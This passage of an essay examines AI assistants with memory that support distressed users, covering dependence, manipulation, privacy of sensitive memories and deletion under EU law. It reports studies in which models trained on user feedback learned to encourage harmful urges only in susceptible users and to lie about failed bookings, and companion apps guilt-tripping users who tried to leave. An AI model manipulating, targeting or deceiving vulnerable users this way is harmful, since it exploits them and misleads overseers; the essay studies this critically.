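Clients can become dependent on human therapists too, and therapists expect this and have ways of managing it. At the start, client and therapist agree on what the client wants to change. They review progress every few weeks, and if nothing is improving, they try something else or the therapist refers the client elsewhere. In many therapies, both know roughly how many sessions they will have. Patients at the German clinic where Melzer's team studied alliance, for example, received 12. Towards the end, client and therapist may meet less often, write down what has helped, and talk about what it will be like to stop.

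Some clients lean heavily on a therapist for a while, and that can be part of getting better. A therapist in private practice also earns more if a client stays, but supervisors and professional codes counter this incentive, and therapy is meant to help the client eventually manage without the therapist. Use of an assistant has no planned end. As Vecchione and colleagues point out, companies have a commercial interest in continued use, and their products do little to help people disengage.

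Planned endings can't carry over unchanged, because Callum still needs help with his essays, but he could end the nightly reassurance. If he and the assistant have already agreed that he will rely on it less, they could set a goal with a date, such as coping with exam worries mostly without the assistant by June. At the end of each month they could check how many nights he asked for reassurance, whether he has talked to his flatmate, and whether he is sleeping better. If nothing has changed, the assistant could suggest the university's counselling service.

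This would require memory, because an assistant that started afresh each night would treat Callum's fortieth request for reassurance like his first. A strict cap on memory in emotional conversations might weaken attachment, but it would also remove the assistant's best way to notice that he was becoming dependent.

Fang and colleagues suggest another approach, in which a chatbot becomes more emotionally distant the more someone uses it, and encourages them to spend time with other people. The encouragement seems sensible, but the distance is riskier because a person in distress may take it as rejection. In their trial, heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. It is kinder to tell Callum about the plan and agree on it with him than to have the assistant gradually become distant without explanation.

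Companies should also plan for endings. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that people protesting GPT-4o's removal discussed how much notice they got, how fast the change was and whether the replacement was ready. A therapist moving away would normally warn clients and help them find someone else. A company retiring a model can at least announce the date well in advance, let users keep their records and explain what will change. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, some young users accepted stricter protections for minors but wanted time to adjust and other sources of support, because they had been using the app to cope.

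### When there is nobody else

The obvious objection is that a warning about letting an assistant replace other help means little to someone who has no other help. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed people who had stopped therapy because of the cost, lost their support when they moved, or worked from home and saw hardly anyone. One could not pay $200 for a session, or even the reduced rate an online service had offered. Another said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through".

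It would be wrong to treat isolated people's nightly use as a problem in itself, because taking the assistant away could leave them with no support at two in the morning. The trials don't show how much the assistant helps them. Kirk and colleagues found no improvement in emotional health after a month of emotional conversations, but they studied the general population. The deactivation trial reports average effects among regular ChatGPT users, which may not hold for isolated people. A better test would compare isolated people who have an assistant with similar people who are still waiting for one, and measure how they feel and whether they find other support.

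Having nobody is also different from not wanting to be a burden. Several of Vecchione's participants had friends or family but felt they had complained to them enough. An assistant that relies on what a user says on a bad night can easily mistake this reluctance for isolation, and memory might correct the mistake. If Callum writes that he has nobody, but last week mentioned that his flatmate had cooked for him, the assistant could ask whether the flatmate knows how bad things are. If he says the flatmate is part of the problem, the assistant should accept that.

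Even real isolation may not last. Someone on a waiting list for counselling will eventually get an appointment, and may then dread telling a stranger everything from the beginning. If the user agrees, an assistant that remembers months of their conversations could make that first appointment easier by helping them write a one-page summary for the counsellor.

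## Manipulation by an assistant that knows the user

Months of conversation with someone could help an assistant prepare them for counselling, but could also help it influence them. It may have a record of whom they love, what they feel guilty about and which arguments they tend to give in to.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator exploits someone's weaknesses to steer their decisions without their noticing. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement, while coercion takes away their acceptable alternatives.

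But some manipulation is obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives guilt trips and nagging as examples, since their targets usually know what is going on. It also discusses the philosopher Robert Noggle's account, which covers these cases. He holds that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. They may believe something false, feel an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or pay too much attention to something that matters little. Pressure can also make them act against their own better judgement. Noggle's account suits AI assistants better, because a guilt trip can work even on a user who recognises it.

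An assistant can also influence a user such as Ruth without manipulating her. If it tells her that the crisis line is open all night, it persuades her by giving a true and relevant reason to ring. If it says that her week sounds exhausting, it comforts her without steering her towards anything. Comfort becomes manipulative if, for instance, the assistant says that nobody else understands her, and she decides not to ring Leah.

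Some pressure is justified too. Suppose Ruth has taken back her spare tablets, and the assistant urges her more than once to ask Leah to collect them tonight. Some philosophers consider such pressure manipulative even when it isn't coercive. But any alarm Ruth feels would fit the danger, and she chose this step herself when she wrote her safety plan, so the pressure helps her act on her own judgement.

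### Mentioning Ruth's daughter

Suppose Ruth has a nine-year-old daughter, Elsie, whom the assistant remembers from requests for birthday cakes and help with fractions. One night Ruth writes that she is thinking of ending her life. The assistant asks whether she is in immediate danger and tells her how to get urgent help, as it would for anyone. It could then add:

> Think what this would do to Elsie. She would never get over it.

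Or it could add:

> You put Elsie on your plan as a reason to keep going. Does it help to think about her tonight, or does it make things harder?

The first reply is a guilt trip. It might work, but Ruth has said that people telling her to think of her family only made her feel guilty. If she already believes that Elsie would be better off without her, more guilt could strengthen that belief. The second reply reminds Ruth of a reason she gave herself, and makes it easy for her to say that it isn't helping.

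Clinicians often ask suicidal patients about their reasons for living, and many parents mention their children. Normally the patient supplies the reason and the clinician helps them explore it. The clinician can also see the patient's face and change the subject if it is making things worse. An assistant can ask the same questions, but it can judge Ruth's reaction only from her words. The first reply would also be using guilt if a therapist gave it, so the objection applies to people as well as machines.

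Consent makes a difference. If Ruth has asked the assistant to remind her of Elsie on bad nights, the reminder is part of her own plan. Without that request, she may be shocked when the assistant brings up a chat about cakes during a crisis. Even if she has agreed to reminders, the assistant shouldn't use them to make her feel guilty, and she can change her mind. If she writes "don't bring Elsie into this", the assistant should stop mentioning Elsie but still ask whether Ruth is safe.

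*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes assistants that treat what they have learned about a user as a reason to contest the user's current requests. It recommends that the user's present choice remain authoritative. That principle can't settle everything in a crisis, because Ruth's present choice may be the danger, but the assistant can still follow it when deciding which subjects to use to get through to her.

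Truthfulness matters too. Ruth can check whether Elsie is on her plan, but nobody knows that Elsie would never get over Ruth's death. An assistant can also manipulate with accurate statements. A detailed description of Elsie's next birthday without her mother might contain nothing false but serve only to horrify Ruth. And if the record doesn't show that Elsie went to live with her father last week, even a gentle mention of Elsie could hurt Ruth.

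The reply's purpose is harder to judge, because the same sentence about Elsie could lead Ruth to ring Leah or keep her typing for another hour. Better evidence is what the company trained the assistant to achieve and what such conversations usually lead to.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm, which comes from undermining someone's ability to reason, from outcome harm, which comes from what they then believe or do. The guilt trip in the first reply could cause process harm even if it saved Ruth's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view on which manipulation is always wrong to some degree, but a strong enough reason can outweigh the wrong.

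Saving Ruth's life would surely be a strong enough reason to manipulate her if nothing else could work. But the assistant would rarely have grounds to think nothing else could, because it can try an honest reply first. A company also has to choose a policy for every parent in crisis, including those whom guilt would push closer to suicide.

### How manipulation can arise without a plan

An assistant can become manipulative even if nobody designed it to. If a company trains its model to earn approval or keep people talking, the training will strengthen whatever behaviour achieves that, and information about users can show which tactics work on whom.

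A simplified calculation shows why that information matters. Let *p* be the share of users who would reward a harmful reply, such as encouragement to drink. Let *g* be the reward that the model gains by giving this reply to one of them, and *k* the reward it loses by giving it to anyone else. A model that can't tell users apart gains on average only if

*pg* > (1 − *p*)*k*

Suppose a harmful reply gains a reward of *g* from each user in a share *p* and loses *k* with each of the rest. If *p* is 2%, a model that can't tell users apart gains overall from the harmful reply only if *g* is more than 49 times *k*. A model that can tell them apart needs only *g* > 0, because it can give the harmful reply only to the users who reward it, and the other 98% no longer discourage it.

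In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can learn to manipulate only the users who are susceptible. They trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to use drugs, and only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging those urges. Notes on each user's background suggested that this 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent. The model learned to encourage the 2% while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Models also learned to target users when the notes didn't call anyone gullible.

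The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety training did little, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it backfired with a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings. After filtering, the assistant steered people away from booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the model that targeted 2% of users and the original model.

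The experiment used 2024 models and simulated users that the team designed to be exploitable, so it shows what behaviour training on user feedback can produce, but not how common that behaviour is in current products. Williams and colleagues also raise the possibility that a memory feature could confine harmful behaviour to a single user's profile, where a general test would be unlikely to find it.

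Philosophers disagree about whether influence that nobody intended counts as manipulation. One answer is that it does if the designers didn't take enough care to prevent it. This seems right for assistants, since Ruth would need protection from the guilt trip whether or not anyone planned it.

In a later study of part of this process, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, with topics in public policy, finance and health. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and, in one condition, also told it to use manipulative tactics. The model could manipulate when told to, and it changed some people's beliefs and behaviour. Because the researchers supplied the goal, the results don't show how often training alone produces manipulation.

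A company that trains its assistant to prolong conversations could end up rewarding expressions of romantic interest and false claims of sentience. In the logs of harmed users that Moore and colleagues studied, conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations from a small group of heavy users.

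Assistants are also under pressure to please their users. Vecchione and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew a model update in April 2025 after users complained of excessive validation, though this doesn't show that the model targeted particular people. The effect could be harder to notice in therapy. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) warns that a robot might stick to strategies its user finds comfortable and avoid harder ones that the user needs.

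Developers can also build this kind of memory on purpose. *MERIT* (2026) describes an agent that negotiates prices with invented customers over several years. After each conversation, it stores notes on which concessions worked and retrieves them the next time. This is ordinary bargaining for a sales agent, but an emotional-support assistant could similarly note that a user always stays in the conversation when it sounds hurt.

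### When the user says goodbye

The clearest evidence of manipulation in commercial products concerns users who are trying to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app.

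In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were attempts to manipulate the user into staying, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would miss, and in some the companion role-played grabbing the user. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. None of its replies were manipulative, so companion apps don't have to behave this way.

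The team then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When the companion replied with an ordinary farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent an average of 3.60. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary one. Curiosity and anger helped explain this, but enjoyment didn't. In a sample of the conversations that continued, about three quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

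Guilt didn't explain the effect either, but the participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to depend on users already feeling close to it. They also used new accounts or fresh chats in the audit, so earlier conversations couldn't affect the replies. An assistant that remembers a user for months might make guilt more effective, and it could choose what to make them feel guilty about.

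Even so, an assistant should sometimes try to keep a user talking. If Ruth writes that she has tablets beside her and then says goodbye, her message gives the assistant a good reason to do so, and it should ask whether she has taken any and urge her to get help. It has no such reason when Callum says he is off to bed, and a question like "Before you go, what did your mum say?" can wait until morning.

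### Whether personal information makes AI more persuasive

Salvi, Gallotti and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some of the human and GPT-4 debaters were given their opponent's gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation (Gizmodo, *AI gets really good at debating when it knows who you are*). When GPT-4 with this information and human debaters were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. It raised the odds of greater agreement after the debate by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%).

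Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and not statistically significant, according to the study's 2024 preprint. Both results compare GPT-4 with people, so they don't establish that the information made the difference. Testing that would require comparing an AI that has the information with one that doesn't.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this on a far larger scale. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. The team also used such information, and nine facts such as age and party, to train models or select their replies. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no method in any experiment added more than 1 point.

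Telling the models to provide facts and evidence had a much larger effect, adding 2.29 points compared with telling them only to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. Its lead over debaters given extra coaching disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. An AI can therefore be very persuasive without knowing much about its user.

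Wrong information about a user can even make an assistant less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that donation appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones, while personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies. An assistant that confused Elsie with Ruth's niece might lose Ruth's attention altogether.

The political experiments are only weak reassurance about Ruth, though. Evidence about a tax policy is relevant to almost everyone, while her reasons for living are her own. An assistant that knew only her age and political party could infer little about them, but it may learn a great deal from months of conversation.

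A small study suggests that information about someone's state in the moment could also make a chatbot more persuasive. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot through a virtual reality headset. In some conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Over the whole study, participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

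This is hidden influence in Susser's sense, because people couldn't guard against what they didn't know about. But the chatbot without the data also lacked the instructions to adapt, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the data. An assistant could use changes in Ruth's writing in the same way.

Months of good advice might also make people easier to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI persuaders with a helpful record were more effective than those with a mixed one, but not clearly more effective than they were in the first trial, when people had no record to judge them by. Perhaps a good record mostly preserves the trust people start with.

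### What researchers have not measured

None of these experiments gave an AI months of a person's real history and measured how far it could sway them while they were in distress. The debates used demographic facts, the political experiments added opinions, and the farewell audit deliberately excluded earlier chats. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for systematic tests of personalisation and for studies that follow people over time in real settings.

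To measure how real memories affect an assistant's persuasiveness, researchers could ask consenting long-term users about a harmless decision, such as whether to go to bed earlier, and randomly assign the assistant to argue with or without its memory. People may respond differently when they are desperate, but testing guilt trips on people in crisis would be unethical.

To test its assistant's replies to users in a crisis, a company could send it the same message with pairs of user histories that differ only in signs of vulnerability. For example, one history might show that the user usually gives in when pressed, and the other that he doesn't. If the assistant pressed harder with the first history, the company would have found targeting that average scores miss. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict whether it changed anyone's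 mind, so the test would not show how many people the replies would sway.

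## Privacy and the use of sensitive memories

An assistant can invade Ruth's privacy without trying to influence her. Suppose she asks for a quick supper to cook before choir, and the assistant suggests soup "because last month was so hard". The memory is accurate and nobody else has seen the reply. She may still feel exposed, because she mentioned her suicide attempt to get through a bad night, and the assistant has now alluded to it when she only asked about supper.

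Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, accounts for this. Under this theory, people share information in a setting with its own norms, and a later flow of that information violates privacy if it breaks those norms. Whether it does depends on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. If Ruth's GP told her employer about the attempt, the information would go to the wrong recipient. In the chat about soup, the recipient is still the same assistant, but the terms have changed, because Ruth shared the information to get help on one particular night.

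*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to analyse interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States. Participants evaluated the same disclosure with two recipients in mind, an assistant that doesn't judge them and a company that holds their data. Whether they told the assistant more or less than they would tell a person depended on which recipient they were thinking of. Memory saved them from explaining their needs again, but it also carried information about their disability into conversations where it didn't belong.

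### Deciding what to store

A company that builds an assistant has to decide whether to store a disclosure, when to retrieve it, whether to let it shape a reply, and whether to share it with anyone else. Ruth may want a different answer to each question. She might be glad that the assistant remembers the attempt, but want it to retrieve the memory only on bad nights, never mention the attempt first, and never share the memory with anyone else.

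ChatGPT users seldom ask for the memories it saves about them. Dash, Wu and colleagues analysed 2,050 saved memories donated by 80 users for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). In 96% of cases, they found no request to remember anything in the user's message. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the users, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unless the user asked. These figures are rough because the researchers identified requests by keyword search, which would miss unusual wording, and the model they used to label sensitive memories agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

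A memory can be sensitive without mentioning health. Dash and colleagues give the example of an entry saying that a user fears failure, especially in career decisions. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 people what they had told an AI and later wanted it to forget. The answers fell into 15 categories, including feelings such as shame and despair, and negative opinions of oneself. Some people had said more than they intended because they were distressed, drunk or short of sleep. Others had tried to delete something and doubted that it was "truly gone".

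The same team built a filter that keeps whole conversations out of memory if they touch on a category the user has chosen to protect. Fifteen people tried it and rated it more trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. By default, it protects all 15 categories and removes a protected conversation after 24 hours. With those settings, Ruth could talk freely on a bad night, but the assistant would lose the safety plan she had shared unless she relaxed the protection for that conversation.

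### Bringing up the past uninvited

*HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how often AI assistants use a sensitive memory without a good reason. It uses 2,400 harmless prompts, such as a request for ideas for a quiet Saturday, each paired with a fictional user's history in which the researchers marked one sensitive disclosure. They gave four models each prompt alone, with the full history, and with the entries that each of three memory systems retrieved.

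A judge, GPT-5.4, gave each reply a value *v* from 0 to 1 for using earlier information that was absent from the prompt and that the user hadn't asked the model to use. For *N* replies, the score is

UIS = (100 / *N*) Σ*v*<sub>i</sub>

UIS stands for Unsolicited History Integration Score. A score of 0 means that the model never brought up the user's history unprompted, and higher scores are worse. The table also shows the effect of a one-sentence instruction to hold back, which the researchers tested with one of the memory systems.

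| Model | Without memory | With memory | With memory and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 8.9–26.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 51.3–72.0 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.1 | 57.4–83.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 | 69.7–82.2 | 0.1 |

In one example, a user wanted a quiet outing to clear her head. All four models suggested a spot by the water near her mother's old house, where she went to reflect on her mother's life. Nothing in her message indicated whether she would find that suggestion lovely or painful.

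Scores stayed low, between 0.0 and 2.0, when the only memory was an ordinary preference. A single sentence nearly eliminated the problem, so the high scores seem to reflect a lack of instructions more than an inability to hold back.

Better retrieval alone would probably not fix this problem. The three memory systems returned the marked disclosure in only 23% to 30% of cases, but scores were about as high when they missed it, because they returned other sensitive entries or summaries. If Ruth's assistant left out the entry about her attempt but retrieved one about her week in hospital, the chat about soup could go just as badly.

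In a separate experiment, the researchers put only the marked disclosure in memory and added a sentence to the prompt inviting the model to use what the user had shared earlier. On another scale from 0 to 100, use of the disclosure rose by 27.0 to 41.3 points. The replies were no more helpful and went slightly further beyond the request, by 1 to 4 points. In a smaller test, where users reopened the sensitive subject themselves, judges found that 48% to 85% of replies went too far. So permission to use a memory needs limits. If Ruth asks where to park at the hospital, she hasn't asked to discuss why she was admitted.

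The judge belongs to the same family as GPT-5.4-mini, which scored best, but a Claude model ranked the four models in the same order. Two human annotators also scored 600 replies, and 92% of their scores were within 10 points of the judge's.

*HUSH-Bench* doesn't settle what an assistant should do in a crisis, because it excludes every prompt that presented an urgent safety need. Its rule is that a sensitive history should affect a reply only if the user's current message gives a reason to use it, which it calls a current-turn warrant. "I can't keep doing this" gives the assistant a reason to retrieve Ruth's safety plan, while a request for soup doesn't. Nobody has shown that the sentence that worked well on Saturday plans would still allow the assistant to use the safety plan when Ruth needs it. A company should test such a sentence on messages like Ruth's before adding it.

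The score also measures only visible use of the past. If the assistant asks Ruth about suicide sooner than it would ask Ines, but doesn't say why, the score might not change. Such hidden use is less intrusive but harder for Ruth to notice and correct.

### When people like being remembered

People don't reliably prefer replies that use their memories. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT, with one reply in each pair drawing on their own memories. When the model had an ordinary instruction to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the reply with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time. When it was told to use personal details whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. When it was told to use memories only if they would clearly improve the answer, participants slightly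 favoured the reply with memory, by 43.3% to 40.6%.

Under the ordinary instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's replies with memory and Gemini 3.1 Pro's without it. The researchers told people to leave out sensitive information and picked pairs in which memory had made a large difference, so the figures are weak evidence of how Ruth would feel about a reply that mentioned her attempt. People might mind more when a reply uses sensitive memories.

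Companies should be careful about using AI models to judge replies that draw on memory. In comparisons with a clear winner, people chose the reply with memory 45% of the time, while an AI judge chose it 67% of the time and a model built to score replies chose it 81% of the time. An assistant trained on such AI judgements would learn to mention the past more than its users want.

In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight users of AI companions about good and bad uses of memory. One liked it when her companion asked whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried, but disliked being asked "are you okay?" while she was happily singing karaoke, two days after a low mood. Another had opened a new conversation to get away from a personal problem and didn't want the companion to bring it up.

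The team distinguishes between permission to keep information, to use it in a particular situation, and to mention it. An assistant can ignore a memory, let it influence the reply without mentioning it, mention it, or ask first. With Ruth, it might ignore the attempt when she wants a recipe, but let it prompt the assistant to ask about her safety more readily when she sounds low. It can mention her safety plan on a bad night, since she shared it for that purpose. If it seems useful to talk about what happened last month, the assistant should ask whether she wants to. Asking before every use would be tiresome, though, and on a bad night a question about permissions could delay help. In interviews by Taheri's team, four of the eight people who discussed having a control for each disclosure didn't want one.

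### Who else can read it

An assistant may reveal something sensitive a user has told it while doing an ordinary task. The CIMemories test gives a model a long profile of an invented user and asks it to write to various people on the user's behalf. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives the example of medical history turning up in a bank loan application. According to *It Takes Two* (2026), after 48 tasks a small model had leaked about 26% of the profile details into the wrong setting at least once. Special training kept that figure below 5%. If Ruth asks the assistant to explain a late rent payment to her landlord, it should not mention the hospital unless she tells it to.

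Other people may also read the record directly. A therapist has a professional duty to keep what Ruth says confidential, with exceptions such as when someone is in serious danger. Legal protection for that confidentiality varies by country. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts generally can't compel a licensed psychotherapist to reveal what a patient said in therapy. English law has no equivalent privilege, so a court can order a therapist to disclose relevant notes.

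Chats with a general-purpose assistant have no established privilege of this kind in either country. A court may be able to get them from the company or from the user's own devices, for instance in a dispute over custody of Elsie. A lawsuit between other parties can also keep chats from being erased. In May 2025, in the *New York Times* copyright case, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new data under the order ended that September. If Ruth had deleted her disclosure during those months, the company might still have kept it.

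Company staff may also see chats. For example, OpenAI's reviewers do when its systems detect a plan to harm someone else. A therapist's supervisor may hear about a client too, but the client can normally find out who the supervisor is and what rules they must follow.

Many people are most afraid of someone at home reading their conversations with an assistant. In *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a study in Saudi Arabia, people who shared ChatGPT accounts to save money described finding medical records and private family messages in the history. Some had bought a share in an account from strangers. Parents also used shared accounts to monitor their children. Therapy has no close equivalent to this risk, because a relative can't normally read a therapist's notes by picking up a phone.

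Memory adds a further risk on a shared account, because someone can learn a secret without looking for it. Suppose Ruth has deleted the chat about her suicide attempt, but a saved fact about it remains. Her nephew borrows her laptop to plan a day out. To personalise its reply, the assistant suggests somewhere gentle, given her recent stay in hospital, which reveals the stay to him.

### Health data in European law

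The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about health, including mental health, as a special category of data, and Article 9 prohibits processing it unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers care by professionals who are bound to secrecy, which the company behind a consumer chatbot would struggle to rely on. A third covers emergencies in which somebody's life is at stake, but only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent. National law can add exceptions for substantial public interest.

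The special category can also include inferences. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that it covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, such as a partner's name, which can reveal sexual orientation. In 2024 the court treated customers' online orders of pharmacy medicines as health data, even where the medicines needed no prescription and might have been for someone else. By the same reasoning, a note that Ruth attempted suicide is plainly health data, whether it is called a memory or a safety record, and an estimate of her suicide risk based on her late-night messages very probably is too.

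Regulators have begun to apply these rules to AI memory. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives the most detailed advice in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It requires a system with memory to be designed so that people can see, correct and erase what it holds about them. It also recommends strict retention periods for each type of data, separate memories for separate purposes, and a way to turn off persistent memory in some uses. Telling a model to ignore a memory doesn't count as turning storage off. The AEPD also warns that activity logs can act as a second, hidden memory. Its advice is for organisations that use AI agents and excludes domestic use, so it applies to a consumer's chatbot only by analogy.

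The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists the unintended use or inference of special category data among several new risks from AI agents. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* reports the ICO's warning that explicit consent may be hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice, for example because the system still works if they withhold their sensitive data. Where no exception applies, the regulator suggests technical limits on what the system can infer. Jameson's *Mind the gap* reports that the regulator, now called the Information Commission, set out further expectations for AI developers in October 2026 and asked for evidence on AI agents.

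More guidance is on the way. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees many large technology companies for the whole EU, said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* of 4 December 2026 that it had been in talks with several of these companies about such tools. The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, has drafted guidelines that cover chatbot memory. It planned to adopt them in November, according to Rijo's September report, *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* lists information leaking between contexts and persistent profiling among the risks in the draft.

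### If Ruth deletes the disclosure

Ruth tells the assistant about her suicide attempt. The next morning she feels ashamed and deletes the chat and the memory. Should a separate record of her risk remain?

Turning memory off doesn't stop OpenAI from making limited use of context for safety. When OpenAI announced its safety summaries, it didn't say whether deleting a chat also deletes the summary made from it.

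Supporters of keeping a record can point out that Ruth may be deleting the information when it matters most. Suicide rates after discharge from psychiatric hospital are highest in the first weeks, and a person who has decided to die may delete a disclosure so that nobody asks about it again. Hospitals keep the record of an overdose even if the patient regrets mentioning it. A brief note that only makes the assistant more ready to ask about her safety would be a small intrusion compared with a death.

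An AI company differs from a hospital in ways that weaken the comparison. Clinicians answer to a professional body and use the record to treat her, and she can ask to read it, while an AI company keeps its note for a service she may never use again. The note could also be wrong, like the one that recorded her sister's attempt as hers, and she can't correct a record she believes she has deleted. While it exists, a court could ask for it or a thief could steal it. If a later reply reveals that the company kept the note, perhaps when she needs the assistant's help, she will have good reason to distrust everything else the company has told her about her data.

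The most serious cost would fall on people who haven't disclosed anything yet. If users learn that they can't take back what they say about suicide, some may stop saying it. A simple comparison shows how much this could matter. Let *e* be the share of people who disclose and later delete, *B* the average benefit of keeping a record on one of them, *f* the share who would stop disclosing because of the policy, and *L* the average loss when someone doesn't disclose. Roughly, keeping records does more good than harm only if

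*eB* > *fL*, or *f* < *eB* / *L*

If 5% of people delete their records, and a missed disclosure does five times as much harm as a missing record, the policy does more harm than good when it silences more than 1% of the people who would have disclosed. These numbers are invented, but a missed disclosure probably does much more harm than a missing record. Someone who says nothing gets no urgent help that night, whereas someone whose record is gone can still get help the next time they write. If the assistant asks everyone who sends a worrying message about suicide, it will ask Ruth even without her record.

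The answer depends on *f*, and its real value is unknown. It could be close to zero, since few people read privacy settings, but people do care who keeps their data when somebody tells them. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents would prefer an AI to a human for reading sensitive documents if it neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI if a technology company received the images. That survey asked about paperwork, and a person in despair may behave differently. Researchers could learn more by telling consenting users different things about deletion before a conversation on a moderately sensitive subject, then comparing what the users disclose.

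The GDPR requires companies to tell people how they use their data, even if keeping the record secret could avoid discouraging people from speaking openly. If a company did keep it secret, one news report about it could discourage far more people than an honest policy would.

Keeping the record against Ruth's wishes would also be hard to justify under EU law. If the company relied on her consent, she can withdraw it, and the company must then erase the data unless it has another legal ground. The emergency exception doesn't fit a woman who is calmly changing her settings. UK law allows some processing without consent to protect adults at risk, but only those who can't protect themselves because they need care and support, which is doubtful in Ruth's case.

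On balance, a company should delete the record of self-harm when a user asks, unless the user agreed otherwise beforehand. On a calm day, Ruth could decide that a short note should be kept for two weeks even if she tries to delete it during a crisis, much as some people with bipolar disorder write down in advance how they want others to respond when they are ill. This would protect some people who delete in a panic. Respecting deletion would still leave those who never set this up unprotected, probably including many of the people at greatest risk.

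A user's wish to delete a record counts for less when the record contains a threat against someone else, because the user isn't the one in danger. Even then, the company should tell users in advance that it may retain such records after deletion, keep them only briefly, and let people challenge mistakes, since a novelist's notes for a murder scene can look much like a plan.

Turning memory off is a less clear instruction than deleting a disclosure. Ruth might do it because she is tired of soup recommendations, without thinking about her safety plan. The assistant could tell her in a sentence what it will erase and when, and ask once whether she wants to keep the plan, which needn't mention the attempt. If she says no, it should suggest that she save a copy somewhere she can find it at night, then delete the plan too.

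## Safeguards that should not depend on familiarity

If Ruth deletes her safety plan and turns memory off, the assistant will know no more about her than it knows about Ines. Its next reply has to be good enough without her history, and also when it has a history that is partly wrong. A nurse who has looked after the same patient all week still checks his wristband before giving him a drug. She almost certainly knows who he is, but the check takes seconds and a mix-up could kill him.

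### A test for persistent safeguards

To decide whether a protection should apply to every user, a company can ask whether removing it for someone the assistant knows well would be safe even if the memory behind that decision were wrong, outdated or misleading.

A wrong memory might record that Callum is a nurse when he only said that his sister is. An outdated memory might record that his low moods are about essays, although he handed in the last one in May. A misleading memory is true but suggests the wrong conclusion, as when a love of hiking makes a harmful request look like a question about campfires.

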